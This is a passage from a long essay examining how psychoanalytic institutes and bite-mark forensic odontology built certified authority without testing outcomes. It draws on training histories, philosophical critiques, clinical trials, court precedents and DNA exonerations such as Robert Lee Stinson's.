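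### How an analyst qualifies

Freud's first followers needed no diploma. *All Psychoanalysis is Local* (Kirsner, 2012) describes psychoanalytic societies before the 1920s as scientific clubs without curricula or accredited schools. Freud recommended that future analysts be analysed but did not think this should be required. Some of these analyses lasted only a few weeks, and Freud spent part of the time discussing theory, the student's patients and the group's politics.

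Freud did want control over the name "psychoanalysis". In 1910 he founded the International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA) so that a headquarters could announce that some nonsense was "nothing to do with analysis". His colleague Sándor Ferenczi proposed making Carl Jung president for life, with the power to vet every paper, and the argument was so bitter that the meeting had to break off until the next day. In 1912, after several followers had left, Ernest Jones suggested a small secret committee of loyal analysts. Freud was delighted and gave the members gold rings.

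The training itself took shape in Berlin, where analysts opened a clinic in 1920. Their model had three parts: seminars, supervised treatment of patients, and a personal analysis. Most institutes later copied it. In the United States, the usual route through an institute came to look like this:

1. Senior analysts interview applicants and choose the candidates.
2. The candidate starts an analysis, four or five sessions a week for several years, with one of the institute's approved training analysts.
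3. He attends seminars and treats a few patients under supervision.
4. The institute decides whether he may graduate.
5. After at least five years of practising mainly as an analyst, he may be picked by the institute as a training analyst himself.

Kirsner points out that the last requirement excludes most researchers and university teachers, since therapeutic analysis isn't their main work. The people who choose the next training analysts have therefore all built their careers on practising analysis.

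The personal analysis had a sensible purpose, since an analyst who doesn't know his own prejudices will read them into his patients. But the only way to check whether a candidate had lost his blind spots was to see whether he now agreed with his analyst.

The New York society also had political reasons for making analysis compulsory. It did so only in 1937, when refugees from Europe were arriving, some of them training analysts who had never been analysed. Kirsner says that the Americans were trying to stay dominant over the newcomers, and that nobody had questioned the competence of Americans who had not been analysed.

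For years the training analyst reported to the institute on the candidate. A candidate was supposed to tell his analyst everything, including his doubts about psychoanalysis, and the analyst helped decide whether the candidate would have a career. Institutes eventually stopped requiring these reports, but according to Kirsner, analysts kept passing on their opinions informally.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from within the profession. Siegfried Bernfeld had worked with Freud in Vienna and later settled in San Francisco. In a paper published posthumously in 1962, he recalled that Freud had kept his own teaching analyses free of administrative rules long after the institutes were established, which embarrassed the people Freud ironically called "the authorities". Bernfeld thought issuing diplomas had gradually become the institutes' purpose.

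In 1952 Edward Glover, who had directed research at the London institute, went further and argued that a student whose career depends on overcoming "resistance" to his analyst's satisfaction can hardly defend his scientific judgment against that analyst. The analyst will count his objections as more resistance. Glover saw in this "a tendency inherent in the training situation to perpetuate error". He also described how a senior analyst's new, unchecked idea gets quoted and requoted until it passes for an established finding. Glover had a grievance, having left the British society in 1944 after a long fight with the followers of Melanie Klein, but his point about the student's position doesn't depend on it.

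### Four American institutes

Kirsner's book *Unfree Associations* (2000) is a history of the institutes in New York, Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles. He interviewed more than 150 analysts, many of them several times, but most of the institutes would not let him see records from after the 1940s or 1950s.

Kirsner had expected to find that the medical profession had made psychoanalysis rigid. Instead he found similar quarrels in institutes of every kind, and in each of the four he studied they were at root about who had the right to train. The title of training analyst brought prestige, a supply of students who had to pay for analysis, and supervisees who might become allies. Analysts in private practice also depended on senior colleagues to send them patients, so saying something unpopular at a meeting could lose them income. He compares the appointment of training analysts to a religious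 anointing, and thinks this ritual authority made up for the difference between what a qualification implied and what analysts actually knew.

In Kirsner's account, Anna Freud reported that candidates in London took the same courses for their first years, then chose between a Freudian and a Kleinian programme, and always chose the school of their own training analyst. Germany after the war had no Kleinians because it had no Kleinian training analysts. The two schools disagreed about basic matters, such as what goes on in the mind of a baby, so they could not both be right. By Goldman's reasoning, if every candidate agrees with his analyst whichever school is right, his agreement adds no evidence beyond the analyst's own opinion.

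Kirsner chose institutes with dramatic histories, and people who have lived through a split tend to remember the fighting. He also reports that all four became more open and that the New York institute became far more democratic. He thinks these reforms left the underlying problem in place because they kept the training analysis. He would abolish the post of training analyst, let candidates be analysed by anyone they like, and judge them on their papers and supervised cases. Candidates would then be free of their own analyst's verdict, but their examiners would still be analysts with no outcomes to check their opinions against.

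Otto Kernberg, who became president of the IPA, wrote in 1986 that institutes were between a seminary and a trade school, when they should have been between a university and an art academy. He later published a list of thirty ways institutes destroy their candidates' creativity. A profession whose president publishes such criticism is hard to call closed, but Kernberg was mostly asking for freer thinking, which an institute could provide without ever finding out whether its graduates' patients got better.

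### The psychologists' lawsuit

In 1938 the American Psychoanalytic Association restricted training to physicians. Freud had opposed any such rule, and in 1926 he had written a short book defending analysts without medical degrees after the Viennese authorities pursued his colleague Theodor Reik for quackery. The IPA let the Americans run their own training, and the restriction lasted for half a century, with a few exceptions for researchers.

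In 1985 four psychologists sued the Association, the IPA and two New York institutes on behalf of several thousand others. They argued under antitrust law that physicians were conspiring to keep competitors out of the market. The parties settled in 1988. The Association opened its training to psychologists and other professionals, and the IPA began to admit American institutes that did not belong to the Association.

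The psychologists won entry without anyone having to show whether physicians were better or worse at analysis, and no data existed to show it. Like Thomas Bonham, who fought the College of Physicians in 1610, they persuaded outsiders to look at who controlled licensing and what those people gained from it. The psychologists then went through the same training analysis as everyone else.

### When "no" counts as "yes"

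The idea of resistance is reasonable. A patient who has good reasons for keeping a wish out of mind will probably object when somebody names it. But an analyst goes wrong when he uses the objection as evidence that he has named the right wish.

In 1900 Freud treated an eighteen-year-old he called Dora, whose father's friend had made sexual advances to her. Freud told her that she was in love with the man. She denied it, and Freud wrote that when a patient first hears a repressed thought spoken, her "no" only shows how strong the repression is. Dora broke off the treatment after eleven weeks.

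In a 1937 essay, Freud took up a critic's complaint that analysts play "heads I win, tails you lose", counting agreement as confirmation and disagreement as resistance. Suppose an interpretation has an even chance of being true, and patients reject 60% of true interpretations, because these hurt, but only 40% of false ones. A "no" then raises the chance that the interpretation is true from 50% to 60%, but a "yes" lowers it to 40%, because patients accept false interpretations more often than true ones. An analyst who counts disagreement as evidence for an interpretation must therefore count agreement as evidence against it. If he counts both as support, he would find support whether or not the interpretation was true, so he learns nothing from the patient's answer.

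Freud replied that analysts should not take either answer at face value, but should look at what the patient produces next, such as a new memory or a dream that fits. That rule is much better, but it fails because patients learn what their analysts hope to hear. In 1962 Judd Marmor, an analyst in Los Angeles, observed that patients of every school seem to bring up just the material that confirms their analyst's theory, so that "each theory tends to be self-validating". Experiments have also found that clinicians see the signs they expect in material that doesn't contain them.

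Freud extended the idea of resistance to people outside the consulting room. In 1925 he argued that much of the opposition to psychoanalysis came from emotional sources, because the theory touched the critics' own repressions. This explanation could be used to dismiss any critic. Some critics probably were squeamish about sex, but analysts would have had to answer their arguments to find out whether they were also right. Kirsner remarks that analysts themselves have usually blamed the outside world for their profession's decline, which they would call projection in a patient.

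### Freud's reply to Rosenzweig

In the early 1930s the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig tried to study repression in the laboratory, testing among other things whether people forget puzzles they failed to finish more readily than ones they solved. He sent his results to Freud, who replied in February 1934 that such confirmation could "do no harm" but that he could not put much value on it, because psychoanalysis rested on a wealth of reliable observations that made it independent of experiment.

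Freud thought the matter was closed. He was not fending off a hostile test, since Rosenzweig was on his side. The observations Freud relied on came from analysts in private sessions, and the members of his own association decided which analysts were competent to make them.

### Popper and Grünbaum

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that no observation could count against Freud's theory. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, meaning that he had turned the same drives to a higher purpose. Popper thought Alfred Adler, Freud's former ally, explained cases just as easily. As a young man in Vienna, Popper told Adler about a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's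 theory, and Adler explained the case at once without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience." Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted his earlier cases in the same way and counted each as support for the theory.

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science at Pittsburgh, thought Popper had been too lenient with Freud. In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) he argued that Freud's theory makes many predictions. For example, Freud held that paranoia comes from repressed homosexual wishes. If so, paranoia should become rarer in societies that stop condemning homosexuality, because people there have less reason to repress such wishes. Freud also sometimes changed his mind in response to evidence, as in 1897, when he gave up his theory that hysteria always goes back to sexual abuse in childhood.

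Grünbaum then reconstructed what he took to be Freud's best argument. Freud knew the objection that patients merely accept what a persuasive doctor suggests. In a lecture of 1917 he answered that a patient overcomes his conflicts only if the ideas he is given "tally with what is real in him". Grünbaum spelled out the steps:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of his neurosis.
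2. No neurosis is durably cured without that insight.
3. Psychoanalysis has durably cured some patients.
4. Those patients' insights were therefore correct, and so were the interpretations that led to them.

If the first two premises were true, the argument would be strong. A wrong suggestion could please a patient but could not cure him, so cures would confirm the interpretations and, through them, the theory. The cures would also give psychoanalysis the outcome feedback that its critics said it lacked.

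Together, the premises imply that neuroses never clear up for good by themselves and that no treatment except psychoanalysis can cure them. Both predictions turned out false. Many people with phobias, anxiety or depression recover without treatment, as Freud had conceded by 1926, and other therapies work about as well as psychoanalysis. The cures are therefore no longer evidence for the interpretations, and the objection about suggestion is again unanswered.

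Grünbaum also raised an objection that would hold even if analysts never influenced their patients. Suppose free association does uncover a repressed wish in a woman with a phobia. To show that the wish caused the phobia, an analyst would need to know how often people without phobias have repressed the same wish. Analysts rarely had such a comparison group, because few people without symptoms entered analysis, and those who did were mostly candidates in training.

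Some of Freud's defenders, including the philosophers Paul Ricoeur and Jürgen Habermas, held that psychoanalysis interprets meanings, as a reader interprets a text, and should not be judged as a natural science. Kirsner also places Freud's discoveries among the humanities, though he thinks this makes the institutes' claim to certified expertise harder to justify. Grünbaum replied that Freud plainly meant that repression causes symptoms. A profession that charges to treat illness also seems to owe its patients more than a meaningful interpretation.

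In a 1989 review, David Sachs denied that Freud had leaned so heavily on cures. Freud also drew on dreams, jokes and slips of the tongue, and wanted the whole pattern to persuade. This reading is probably fairer to Freud as a writer, but he interpreted the dreams and slips by the same method that was in question. Jim Hopkins argued that psychoanalysis extends the ordinary way people understand one another. Freud noticed that he dreamed of drinking after eating anchovies, and it seems right that nobody needs a controlled trial to connect the dream with his thirst. The argument becomes less convincing as the proposed cause becomes more remote, such as a forgotten wish at the age of three.

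Popper and Grünbaum can both be partly right, since a theory can be testable even if its supporters explain away every unfavorable result. Laboratory research since Freud has confirmed that much of mental life goes on outside awareness, but it has given far less support to the claim that repressed childhood wishes cause neuroses.

### Analysts count their patients

In 1947 the American Psychoanalytic Association set up a committee to evaluate psychoanalytic therapy. According to Leo Rangell's 1954 account, the committee never managed to agree on what psychoanalysis was. Without a definition, it could not decide which treatments to include in a count of successes.

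The Association tried again in the 1950s with a Central Fact-Gathering Committee, which sent members questionnaires about their own patients. The findings appeared in the Association's own journal as the *Report of Ad Hoc Committee on Central Fact-Gathering Data* (Hamburg, Bibring and colleagues, 1967). Analysts judged that the great majority of patients who had finished treatment were better. As with Benjamin Rush's notebook, the person who treated the patient also judged the outcome, and nobody followed similar people who went untreated, so the survey recorded professional satisfaction more than results.

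In 1952 Hans Eysenck, a psychologist outside psychoanalysis, compiled figures from published reports on neurotic patients.

| Patients | Improved |
|---|---|
| 760 in psychoanalysis | 44% |
| The same, leaving out those who broke off treatment | 66% |
| 7,293 in mixed forms of psychotherapy | 64% |
| Patients in state hospitals, or under family doctors, without psychotherapy | 72% |

Eysenck concluded that these figures failed to show that psychotherapy helped anyone recover. Rosenzweig, who had written to Freud, and others objected that the groups differed in how ill they were and that "improved" meant different things in different reports. The family doctors' patients were claiming disability insurance, and their doctors had given them sedatives and reassurance, so they had received some treatment. In 1971 Allen Bergin went back to the psychoanalytic reports, made other reasonable choices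 about how to count drop-outs and slight improvement, and got 83% improved where Eysenck had 44%. He put recovery without treatment at about 30%.

The range from 44% to 83% for the same patients mostly shows how poor the records were. Eysenck's conclusion about psychotherapy in general did not hold up. Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass combined 375 controlled studies in 1977 and found that the average treated person was better off than 75% of the untreated. But Eysenck was right to ask whether treated patients did better than untreated ones, a question the psychoanalytic institutes had not answered in some thirty years.

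Analysts' most serious attempt to study their own work took place at the Menninger Foundation in Topeka, Kansas. Starting in 1954, researchers there followed 42 patients, some for decades. About half were in psychoanalysis and half in other long therapies. The researchers did not assign patients at random or include an untreated group, so the study can't show how much either treatment helped.

Its leader, Robert Wallerstein, reported in *Forty-Two Lives in Treatment* (1986) that supportive therapy, in which the therapist encourages and advises but interprets little, produced changes as lasting as those from analysis. Patients also often changed more than their insight could explain. These findings went against the researchers' expectations and the second premise of Grünbaum's reconstruction. To his credit, Wallerstein published them while he was president of the IPA.

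### What the trials found

Controlled trials became common only towards the end of the century, and mostly for psychodynamic therapy, a shorter treatment derived from psychoanalysis. It is usually held once a week and face to face, and keeps the interest in unconscious conflict and transference. Its own researchers admit the delay. In *The Evidence-Base for Psychodynamic Psychotherapy With Children and Adolescents*, Midgley, Mortimer and colleagues (2021) say the field was slow to test its effectiveness with children, though they found 28 new studies in little more than three years. *Psychodynamic Therapies for the Treatment of Substance Addictions*, a 2023 meta-analysis, dates the adoption of evidence-based methods to the last few decades.

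The broadest summary is a 2023 umbrella review (a review of earlier meta-analyses) by Falk Leichsenring and colleagues in *World Psychiatry*. *Empirically supported psychodynamic psychotherapy for common mental disorders* (Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues, 2022) set out its protocol in advance. The review covered depression, anxiety, personality disorders and physical symptoms linked to distress. Psychodynamic therapy beat control conditions by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, depending on the disorder. At 0.6, the average treated patient does better than about 73% of the controls. The difference between psychodynamic therapy and other established therapies was close to zero.

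Several of the reviewers are committed to this kind of therapy, and the team's affiliations include the International Psychoanalytic University in Berlin. They have also defended it in print. For instance, *Psychodynamic therapy of depression* (Leichsenring, Luyten and colleagues, 2021) alleges factual errors in Australian and New Zealand guidelines. Researchers' loyalties tend to bias results in favour of the therapy they support, but advocates of every therapy run trials, and a published protocol leaves less room for choosing convenient results. The control groups are a more serious problem, because people on a waiting list or receiving usual care know that they are missing the treatment, which can exaggerate the benefit.

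Trials of longer treatment are rarer. The Tavistock Adult Depression Study, published by Peter Fonagy and colleagues in 2015, enrolled 129 people whose depression had not responded to at least two earlier treatments. It randomly assigned them to usual care, either alone or with about 60 weekly sessions of psychoanalytic therapy.

| | With psychoanalytic therapy | Usual care only |
|---|---|---|
| Partial remission, end of treatment | 32.1% | 23.9% |
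| Partial remission, two years later | 30.0% | 4.4% |
| Complete remission, two years later | 14.9% | 4.4% |

The difference at the end of treatment could easily be due to chance. The later gap in partial remission is much clearer, at about one extra patient in partial remission for every four treated. This is valuable for people whom other treatments had failed, although most of them were still depressed. The extra therapy included a year and a half of regular attention that the comparison group didn't get, so the trial can't show whether the interpretations caused the improvement.

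A German trial led by Marianne Leuzinger-Bohleber, published in 2019, came closer to that question. It compared long psychoanalytic therapy with cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on present thoughts and habits and almost entirely ignores repressed wishes, in 252 people with chronic depression. After three years the patients' depression scores had fallen by 1.83 standard deviations on average, with no significant difference between the treatments. This figure measures change from the start of the trial, so it includes any recovery that would have happened without treatment and is not comparable with the 0.6 to 0.8 in the umbrella review.

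Two therapies with incompatible accounts of depression did about equally well, so success with either one is weak evidence for its account. Some researchers attribute the similar results to what therapies share. Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024), in *Psychotherapy Works*, hold that recognised therapies work well for most common disorders, and that the relationship with the therapist and other factors common to all schools may matter a good deal. Rosenzweig had suggested much the same in 1936. Alternatively, each therapy may work through its own mechanism and happen to have a similar effect. Neither possibility supports Freud's theory much, because that would take a trial showing that accurate interpretations cure people and inaccurate ones don't.

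Psychoanalysis has done much better in trials than astrology did in its tests. On average, psychodynamic therapy meaningfully helps people with depression. But the institutes train their candidates to give the classical treatment of four or five sessions a week for years. There is little evidence about whether that works, because researchers have hardly ever tested it in a randomised trial.

### Autism and public money in France

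Psychoanalysis kept more of its influence in French psychiatry than in American psychiatry. The sharpest conflict in France has been over autism, where the theory itself did harm. In the 1950s and 1960s many clinicians blamed autism on cold or rejecting parents, and Bruno Bettelheim, who ran a school for disturbed children in Chicago, popularised the idea in *The Empty Fortress* (1967). A 1977 twin study by Susan Folstein and Michael Rutter pointed instead to heredity. Both twins were autistic in four of 11 identical pairs and in none of 10 fraternal pairs.

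Jocelyne Guidez, a French senator, told the Senate in November 2025 about her sister, whose first child had Rett syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes loss of purposeful hand use. A psychologist asked the mother whether she had wanted the child and loved her. When the girl did not take an object held out to her, he said it was because she was angry with her mother. The mother could not refute this and began looking for a fault in herself.

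Guidez presented an amendment to the social security budget that would have ended reimbursement from 1 January 2026 for any care based on psychoanalytic theory (quoted in Société Française de Psychologie, *Amendement n° 159*, 2025). The Society, which represents psychologists, protested that nobody had consulted the professionals concerned. The Société Psychanalytique de Paris (2025) called the proposal extremely serious for patients' care. GERPEN (2025), a group that defends psychoanalytic work, wrote to senators that these therapies are not "fakemed". It said they are well studied and attached references, whereas Freud had told Rosenzweig that psychoanalysis did not need such studies.

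The Sénat's official record, *Financement de la sécurité sociale pour 2026* (2025), includes the debate. The committee's rapporteur, Corinne Imbert, pointed out that the health insurance system doesn't cover psychoanalysis as such. It does pay for psychiatrists and psychologists who have trained in it, and she asked how the insurers would know whose work psychoanalysis influenced. The health minister, Stéphanie Rist, agreed that science should guide care but said a budget bill was the wrong place for the change. Guidez withdrew the amendment.

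The decision on autism came from the Haute Autorité de Santé (HAS), the public body that assesses treatments. In 2012 HAS had said that missing data and divided opinion prevented it from judging psychoanalytic approaches. Its new guidance for children and adolescents, *Trouble du spectre de l'autisme* (2026), published in February, lists psychoanalysis among the methods it does not recommend. HAS gives one of three reasons for each method on that list: no studies, studies too weak to support it, or studies showing that it has no effect. The reason for psychoanalysis is that the studies are too weak. The reason for packing, which is wrapping a child in cold wet sheets and had been used by some psychoanalytically minded psychiatrists, is that studies show it has no effect.

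CIPPA, an association of psychoanalysts who work with autistic people, had refused to take part in the consultation, and its *Les raisons de notre NON-participation à la consultation publique* (2025) calls the authority's position purely ideological. The charge would be more convincing if CIPPA had used the consultation to submit studies. In *Faut-il interdire la psychanalyse en matière d'autisme ?*, a July 2026 debate in ASH, a magazine for social workers, the child psychiatrist Bernard Golse argued that adding psychological care to rehabilitation makes the other treatments work better. A trial could test this by giving both groups the same rehabilitation and only one group psychological care.

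Parents' and patients' groups mostly welcomed the guidance. Autisme France, in its press release *RBPP Enfant & Adolescent* (2026), asked for a law to make it binding, with inspections and penalties. The government was reportedly considering a similar measure, and the deputy Sandrine Dogor-Such, in *Recommandations de la HAS en matière d'autisme*, questioned the health minister about making the guidance compulsory.

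## Bite-mark comparison: a certified expertise that courts accepted

Unlike most psychoanalytic patients, who choose their analyst, a defendant does not choose the dentist who tells a jury that the defendant's teeth made the mark on a murder victim. The jury may send the defendant to prison for life based on that testimony. In the United States, such testimony became routine within about a decade of its first major success in court.

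Forensic odontologists are dentists who work for courts and coroners. They identify bodies from dental records, which is a sound method because X-rays show fillings, roots and the whole set of teeth. They also compare bite marks, which provide much less information. The examiner decides whether human teeth caused an injury. If the examiner thinks so, he compares the injury with casts of a suspect's teeth, often by laying a tracing of their biting edges over a photograph of the wound.

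According to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST, 2016), bite-mark comparison assumes that people's front teeth differ substantially and that skin records the differences reliably. Examiners have no agreed measure of how similar a mark and a set of teeth must be to count as a match, so each uses their own judgment.

### The Marx case

In February 1974 somebody strangled Lovey Benovsky, an elderly Californian, and left an oval wound on her nose. Police suspected Walter Marx, who rented a room from her at weekends. He spent about 40 days in jail rather than let a dentist take casts of his teeth. After he gave in, investigators exhumed Benovsky's body in Texas, seven weeks after her death, to take an impression of the wound. Three dentists testified that Marx had bitten her, and one of them said this was "without a doubt". The judge, sitting without a jury, convicted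 him of voluntary manslaughter.

Marx appealed, and the California Court of Appeal decided his case in *People v. Marx* (1975). California courts normally admitted a new scientific technique only if experts in the field generally accepted it. The appeal judges conceded that there was "no established science" of identifying people from bite marks and no evidence of systematic experiments. They still upheld the testimony, because the trial judge could examine the casts and photographs himself and the dentists had used established tools such as X-rays and microscopes.

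This reasoning is weak because a judge can see that a wound resembles a suspect's teeth, but not how many other people's teeth would resemble it just as well. In 1960 the British dentist Ron Fearnhead matched bites in cheese, apples and chocolate to the right dental models, then found an unrelated model that fitted one of the marks equally well. He warned that courts should never admit identifications from bruises in flesh. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists his warning as the first of many similar ones.

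The Marx decision also rested on an unusually clear bite mark. One of the dentists, Gerald Vale, had refused to testify in earlier cases because the marks lacked detail, and he called this one the clearest he had ever seen. The trial judge said the bite mark alone might have left him with a reasonable doubt.

### A board and a chain of precedents

Forensic dentists founded the American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO) in 1976. It certifies dentists as diplomates if they can document experience in the field and pass an examination set by existing diplomates. The board published guidelines for bite marks in 1986, but examiners did not have to follow them. Certification made it easy for lawyers to present a witness as an expert, though nobody had shown that diplomates could match bites to biters more accurately than other dentists.

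Later courts relied on earlier ones. The California Court of Appeal upheld bite-mark testimony again in *People v. Slone* (1978), and judges in other states cited the California decisions. According to Giannelli's *Bite Mark Analysis*, several courts eventually took judicial notice of the method's reliability, meaning they treated it as beyond reasonable dispute and required no proof. Following precedent is part of a judge's job because the law values consistency. But like Goldman's echoing experts, twenty courts that admit a method because the first one did add no further evidence that it is reliable.

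According to *Bite-Mark Evidence*, a Michigan Courts guide for judges, a Michigan appeal court found in 1989 that scientists generally accepted bite-mark evidence. A federal court later discredited the expert Michigan prosecutors had used most, partly because the odds he quoted to juries had no sound basis.

### Verdicts as the answer key

A dentist who testified usually learned only whether the jury convicted. Suppose juries convict in 90 of every 100 trials in which a dentist declares a match, whether or not he is right. His side then wins 90 of those trials whether he was right in 95 of them or in 40. Either way, he can truthfully tell the next jury that he has testified many times and that courts have accepted his evidence.

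Researchers made the same mistake of relying on verdicts when they tested examiners. In a study from the late 1990s, forensic dentists and other participants judged from photographs whether an adult or a child had made the bites in 50 court cases, and the researchers scored the answers against the verdicts. At an ABFO workshop in 1999, 32 diplomates compared four bite marks with seven sets of teeth. Three of the marks came from criminal cases, and the organisers presumed that the convicted defendants were the biters. If a jury had convicted the wrong man, an examiner who correctly cleared him would have been scored as wrong.

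### Distinctive teeth and unreliable skin

In 1984, Raymond Rawson, an ABFO diplomate, and his colleagues published the best-known argument that each person's teeth are unique. They measured 397 bites in wax and calculated that the front teeth of the lower jaw could be arranged in about 6 trillion ways. Six teeth with about 135 possible positions each would give roughly that number, but only if each tooth's position were independent of the others. Rawson's team assumed this independence, although a crooked tooth in a crowded mouth pushes its neighbours out of line. They also never compared the bites with one another.

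Mary Bush and colleagues at the University at Buffalo compared scans of 344 dental casts with one another. Under Rawson's assumptions, the chance of finding a single pair that matched on five teeth was less than one in a million. They found 32 matches among the 58,996 possible pairs, or about one in 1,800. If that rate held in a town of 100,000 people, a suspect would share his five-tooth pattern with about 50 others.

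Those scans recorded teeth under ideal conditions, but skin stretches, swells and bruises. In a 2015 experiment, Lewis and Marroquin pressed dental stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers who held their arms in four positions. The marks distorted the width of single teeth by up to 54% and of the whole arch by up to 42%. Bush's team also used one set of teeth to make repeated bite marks on cadavers, and no two marks looked the same.

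### Certified examiners disagree

In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that nobody had established that skin can record and keep a unique pattern of teeth. The committee still thought it reasonable to assume that "the process can sometimes reliably exclude suspects". Even to exclude suspects reliably, examiners had to agree on more basic questions, and two examiners set out to test whether they did.

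Freeman and Pretty (2015), in *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, sent photographs of 100 injuries to 103 diplomates, without telling them anything about the cases. Adam Freeman later served as president of the board, whose own flow chart supplied the questions:

1. Is there enough evidence to give an opinion on whether this is a human bite mark?
2. Is it a human bite mark, suggestive of one, or not one?
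3. Can individual arches and tooth marks be identified?

The 39 diplomates who finished had an average of 20 years' experience. PCAST, which reports figures for 38 of them, says they were unanimous on the first question for only four of the 100 injuries. At least 90% agreed on all three questions for only eight.

The researchers didn't know what had caused each injury, so they measured agreement, not validity. But, as with the astrologers in the 2024 test, examiners who disagree this often cannot all be accurate. Some of the photographs may have been too poor to judge, but the first question was whether they were, and examiners rarely agreed on the answer. Fifteen odontologists in Australia disagreed just as widely about six marks, and the most experienced tended to differ most, although living victims had confirmed that five of the marks were bites.

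Other researchers tested whether examiners could match a bite to the right teeth. PCAST's report describes four of these tests.

| Published | Examiners | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 2 | Match bites in pig skin to the teeth of 24 volunteers | 28% wrong at once, 65% after an hour, 84% after a day |
| 2001 | 32 diplomates | Compare four marks with seven sets of teeth | 11% of wrong pairings rated at least possible |
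| 2001 | 10 diplomates | Match bites in pig skin to one of two sets of teeth | 15.9% false matches |
| 2010 | 9 diplomates | Judge bites by a person whose teeth were not among those supplied | 17% false matches |

These results are better than guessing, since someone choosing at random among 24 volunteers would be wrong 96% of the time. Fresh bites in pig skin therefore carried information about who made them, though most of it was gone a day later. But a false match in one case out of six is far too many for a criminal court. If police have ten suspects, one of whom is the biter, and the examiner always recognises the biter, he will also match one or two of the nine innocent suspects. Any particular match is then right only about 40% of the time. The first test appeared in the same year as the Marx decision.

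PCAST concluded that bite-mark analysis was far from meeting scientific standards, thought it was unlikely to meet them, and advised against spending much money on improving it. NIST reviewed more than 400 sources and found that the data did not support the claims that front teeth are unique, that their pattern transfers accurately to skin, or that examiners can interpret the marks. NIST finalized its report in 2023 with only minor changes.

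### The examiners' replies

In a comment on NIST's draft, Denise Murmann, an ABFO diplomate, wrote that the research was missing partly because "it is not allowed" (NIST, 2022). She had offered to let her parents bite her arms so that colleagues could try to tell which parent had made which mark. Three universities refused on ethical grounds, and a journal editor told her he would not publish the results.

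Her complaint is partly fair, since pigs and cadavers are imperfect substitutes for living victims. But the board could have used photographs to measure how often examiners agreed, decades before Freeman and Pretty did. It could also have used its own cases once DNA testing existed, because biters often leave saliva. Examiners could have recorded their opinions on a mark before the laboratory reported, then kept count of how often they were right.

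A standards committee of forensic dentists objected to the claim that nobody has shown teeth to be unique. It argued that two different people must have two different sets of teeth. This is surely true if one measures finely enough, but an examiner needs differences large enough to show in a bruise. Salem Altalie, replying for the Australasian College of Legal Medicine, wrote that bite marks should support DNA evidence and never be used alone. But if DNA in saliva from the wound has already identified the biter, the dentist can add little.

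Souviron and Haller (2017), in *Analysis, Comparison, and Misinterpretation*, asked critics who wanted a ban to separate deciding whether an injury is a bite from naming the biter. They argued that the first task has many uses on its own. For example, it can help a pathologist choose where to swab for saliva, and a mistake only wastes a swab. An examiner who tells a jury that an injury is a human bite has a weaker case, because Freeman and Pretty's diplomates disagreed on whether injuries were bites.

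Eleven forensic odontologists published a longer defence called "Epidermis and Enamel". It acknowledged the wrongful convictions, but according to *The Bite Mark Dentists and the Counterattack on Forensic Science Reform*, it did not answer the main criticism, that the method is too unreliable for courts to admit.

### Robert Lee Stinson

DNA testing eventually gave courts a way to check bite-mark evidence without relying on dentists or juries. The Innocence Project's *Description of Bite Mark Exonerations* (2023) lists the cases, one of which involved the board at every stage.

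In November 1984 somebody beat 63-year-old Ione Cychosz to death in Milwaukee and left bite marks on her body. Detectives noticed that Robert Lee Stinson, a young man who lived nearby, had a damaged front tooth. Lowell Thomas Johnson, an ABFO diplomate, compared casts of Stinson's teeth with the wounds and concluded that teeth identical to Stinson's must have made them. Prosecutors asked for a second opinion from Rawson, whose paper on the uniqueness of teeth had appeared the year before the trial. He said Johnson's methods met the board's standards and called the evidence overwhelming.

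The prosecution had no other physical evidence. The jury convicted Stinson in 1985, and he received a life sentence. A Wisconsin appeals court upheld the conviction and the use of bite-mark testimony, so the case became a precedent for admitting such testimony.

Stinson's jury heard from two certified experts, one of whom had checked the other's work, and an appeal court later reviewed the conviction. These were the usual safeguards, but the experts shared the same training and assumptions, and the appeal judges had no independent evidence of who bit Cychosz.

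Lawyers from the Wisconsin Innocence Project later had a laboratory test saliva from the victim's sweater, and the DNA was not Stinson's. Four other forensic dentists re-examined the marks and excluded him. He left prison in January 2009 after more than 23 years, and the DNA eventually led police to another man, who was convicted. The four dentists used the same method as those who had accused Stinson, so without the DNA their report would only have shown that experts disagreed.

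In its comment to NIST, the Innocence Project counted 29 exonerations and seven wrongful indictments in American bite-mark cases up to 2021. Keith Harward spent 34 years in prison in Virginia before DNA pointed to another sailor from his ship. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people dentists have testified against, and in many old cases no saliva survives to test.

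### Courts and the board in 2025 and 2026

The board has narrowed its claims. Under its 2018 standards, an examiner may report that a set of teeth is excluded, that it is not excluded, or that the comparison is inconclusive, but may not declare a match. This is an improvement on telling a jury that there is no doubt, but the method is the same, and NIST's reviewers found that the data do not support even decisions to exclude or not exclude. *Forensic Odontology in the Digital Era*, a 2025 review, reports that the board now stresses validation and warns against overstatement.

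In 2016 the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended that judges stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until the method had been validated. The American Bar Association's *Once Bitten Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony* reported in June 2024 that Marx was still a precedent and that no American court had ruled the method inadmissible. Judges have mostly acted on old convictions, case by case.

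Jimmie Duncan's case in Louisiana took 27 years. A jury sentenced him to death in 1998 for killing his girlfriend's 23-month-old daughter. *He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis* (Webster, 2025) describes a video in which the dentist Michael West presses a mould of Duncan's teeth into the child's body. West didn't testify, because the ABFO had suspended him for misidentifying marks in other cases, but his analysis was central to the prosecution. The board had disciplined West but took no action against the method. West has since said he no longer thinks bite-mark analysis is reliable enough for court.

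A judge declared Duncan innocent in April 2025, but he stayed in prison for another seven months (Balko, 2026, *The framing of Chris Duncan*). The Louisiana Supreme Court upheld the ruling in June 2026. Prosecutors could still try him again (Kissinger, 2026, *Jimmie Duncan Deserves His Life Back*).

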